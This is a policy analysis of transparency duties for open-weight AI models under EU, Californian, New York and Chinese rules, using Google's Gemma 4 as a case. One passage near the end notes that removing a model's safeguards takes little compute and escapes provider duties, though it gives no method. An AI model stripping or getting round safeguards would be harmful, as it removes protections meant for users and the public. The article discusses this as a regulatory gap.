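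Because each company sets its own standard, similar models can receive very different treatment. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, the web version of Özcan and colleagues' report, compares two models from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high weapons risk, while the updated DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on combined capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 wasn't necessarily more dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

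### What Google has to publish about Gemma 4

Gemma 4 is a useful test of these rules because Google signed the Code, has its own framework and released the model in 2026. The largest version has 31 billion parameters. To reach the EU threshold, Google would have had to train it on about

$$D = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 31 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{13}$$

or 54 trillion tokens, almost four times as many as it used for the largest Gemma 3. The California threshold would require 540 trillion. Gemma 4 is therefore probably below the EU threshold and almost certainly below California's.

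| Rules | What Google has to publish about Gemma 4 | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content | None |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Nothing, if the model is below the threshold | None |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing at the time of release | None |
| China's 2023 rules | Nothing, unless Google offers a service to the public there | None |
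| Google's own framework | No result published | None |

A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI, according to CalMatters. The public would again learn about Gemma's training data but not about its refusals.

Google has published the EU summary, but it isn't very informative. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) evaluation gives it 59.54% for transparency and 53.6% for usefulness, a C grade on both. The template requires a list of large public datasets, but Google names only broad sectors, such as education and law. The summary is also nearly the same as the one for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro models, so it reveals little about what is distinctive in Gemma's training data.

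If Gemma 4's licence failed the open-source test, Google would have to prepare documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, but it still wouldn't have to publish a violation rate. If the model crossed the EU threshold, Google would have to give the AI Office a full Model Report, and the public might get a summary.

### Should open releases be exempt?

Supporters of the exemption argue that open models help research and are already more transparent than closed ones. Anyone can test the weights, as Ai2 did with Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Paperwork is also a bigger burden for a university group than for Google, and a group that had to prepare documents for regulators might not publish its model. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to EU GDP, but that figure covers all open science, so it is only weak evidence about the benefits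 of open-weight models.

These are good reasons to spare small developers from preparing documents for regulators. They are less convincing reasons for a large company not to publish the results of tests it has already run. Outsiders can run new tests on open weights, but they can't learn from the weights what the developer knew before release.

The Centre for Future Generations warns of a two-tier system in which closed models are heavily scrutinised while equally capable open ones receive little scrutiny. The EU partly avoids this by denying its open-source exemption to models with systemic risk. But training compute, which the EU uses to help identify these models, is only a rough guide to danger. A small model distilled from a larger one may gain dangerous skills with a fraction of the compute.

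The threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover about 5 to 15 developers, but warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute page that hundreds of models could exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold or adding measures of capability. A capability test would better identify small but dangerous models, but someone would have to run it before anyone knew which rules applied.

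People who alter a model face even fewer duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares the many people who fine-tune models for ordinary work. It also spares almost anyone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered copy, because removing safeguards takes so little compute. Regulators therefore have to rely on the original developer to test the model's resistance to tampering before release.

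Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter requirements for more capable models. This fits the risks better than a blanket exemption and would leave most small models alone. But regulators would first need an agreed way to test what a model can do after someone alters its weights.
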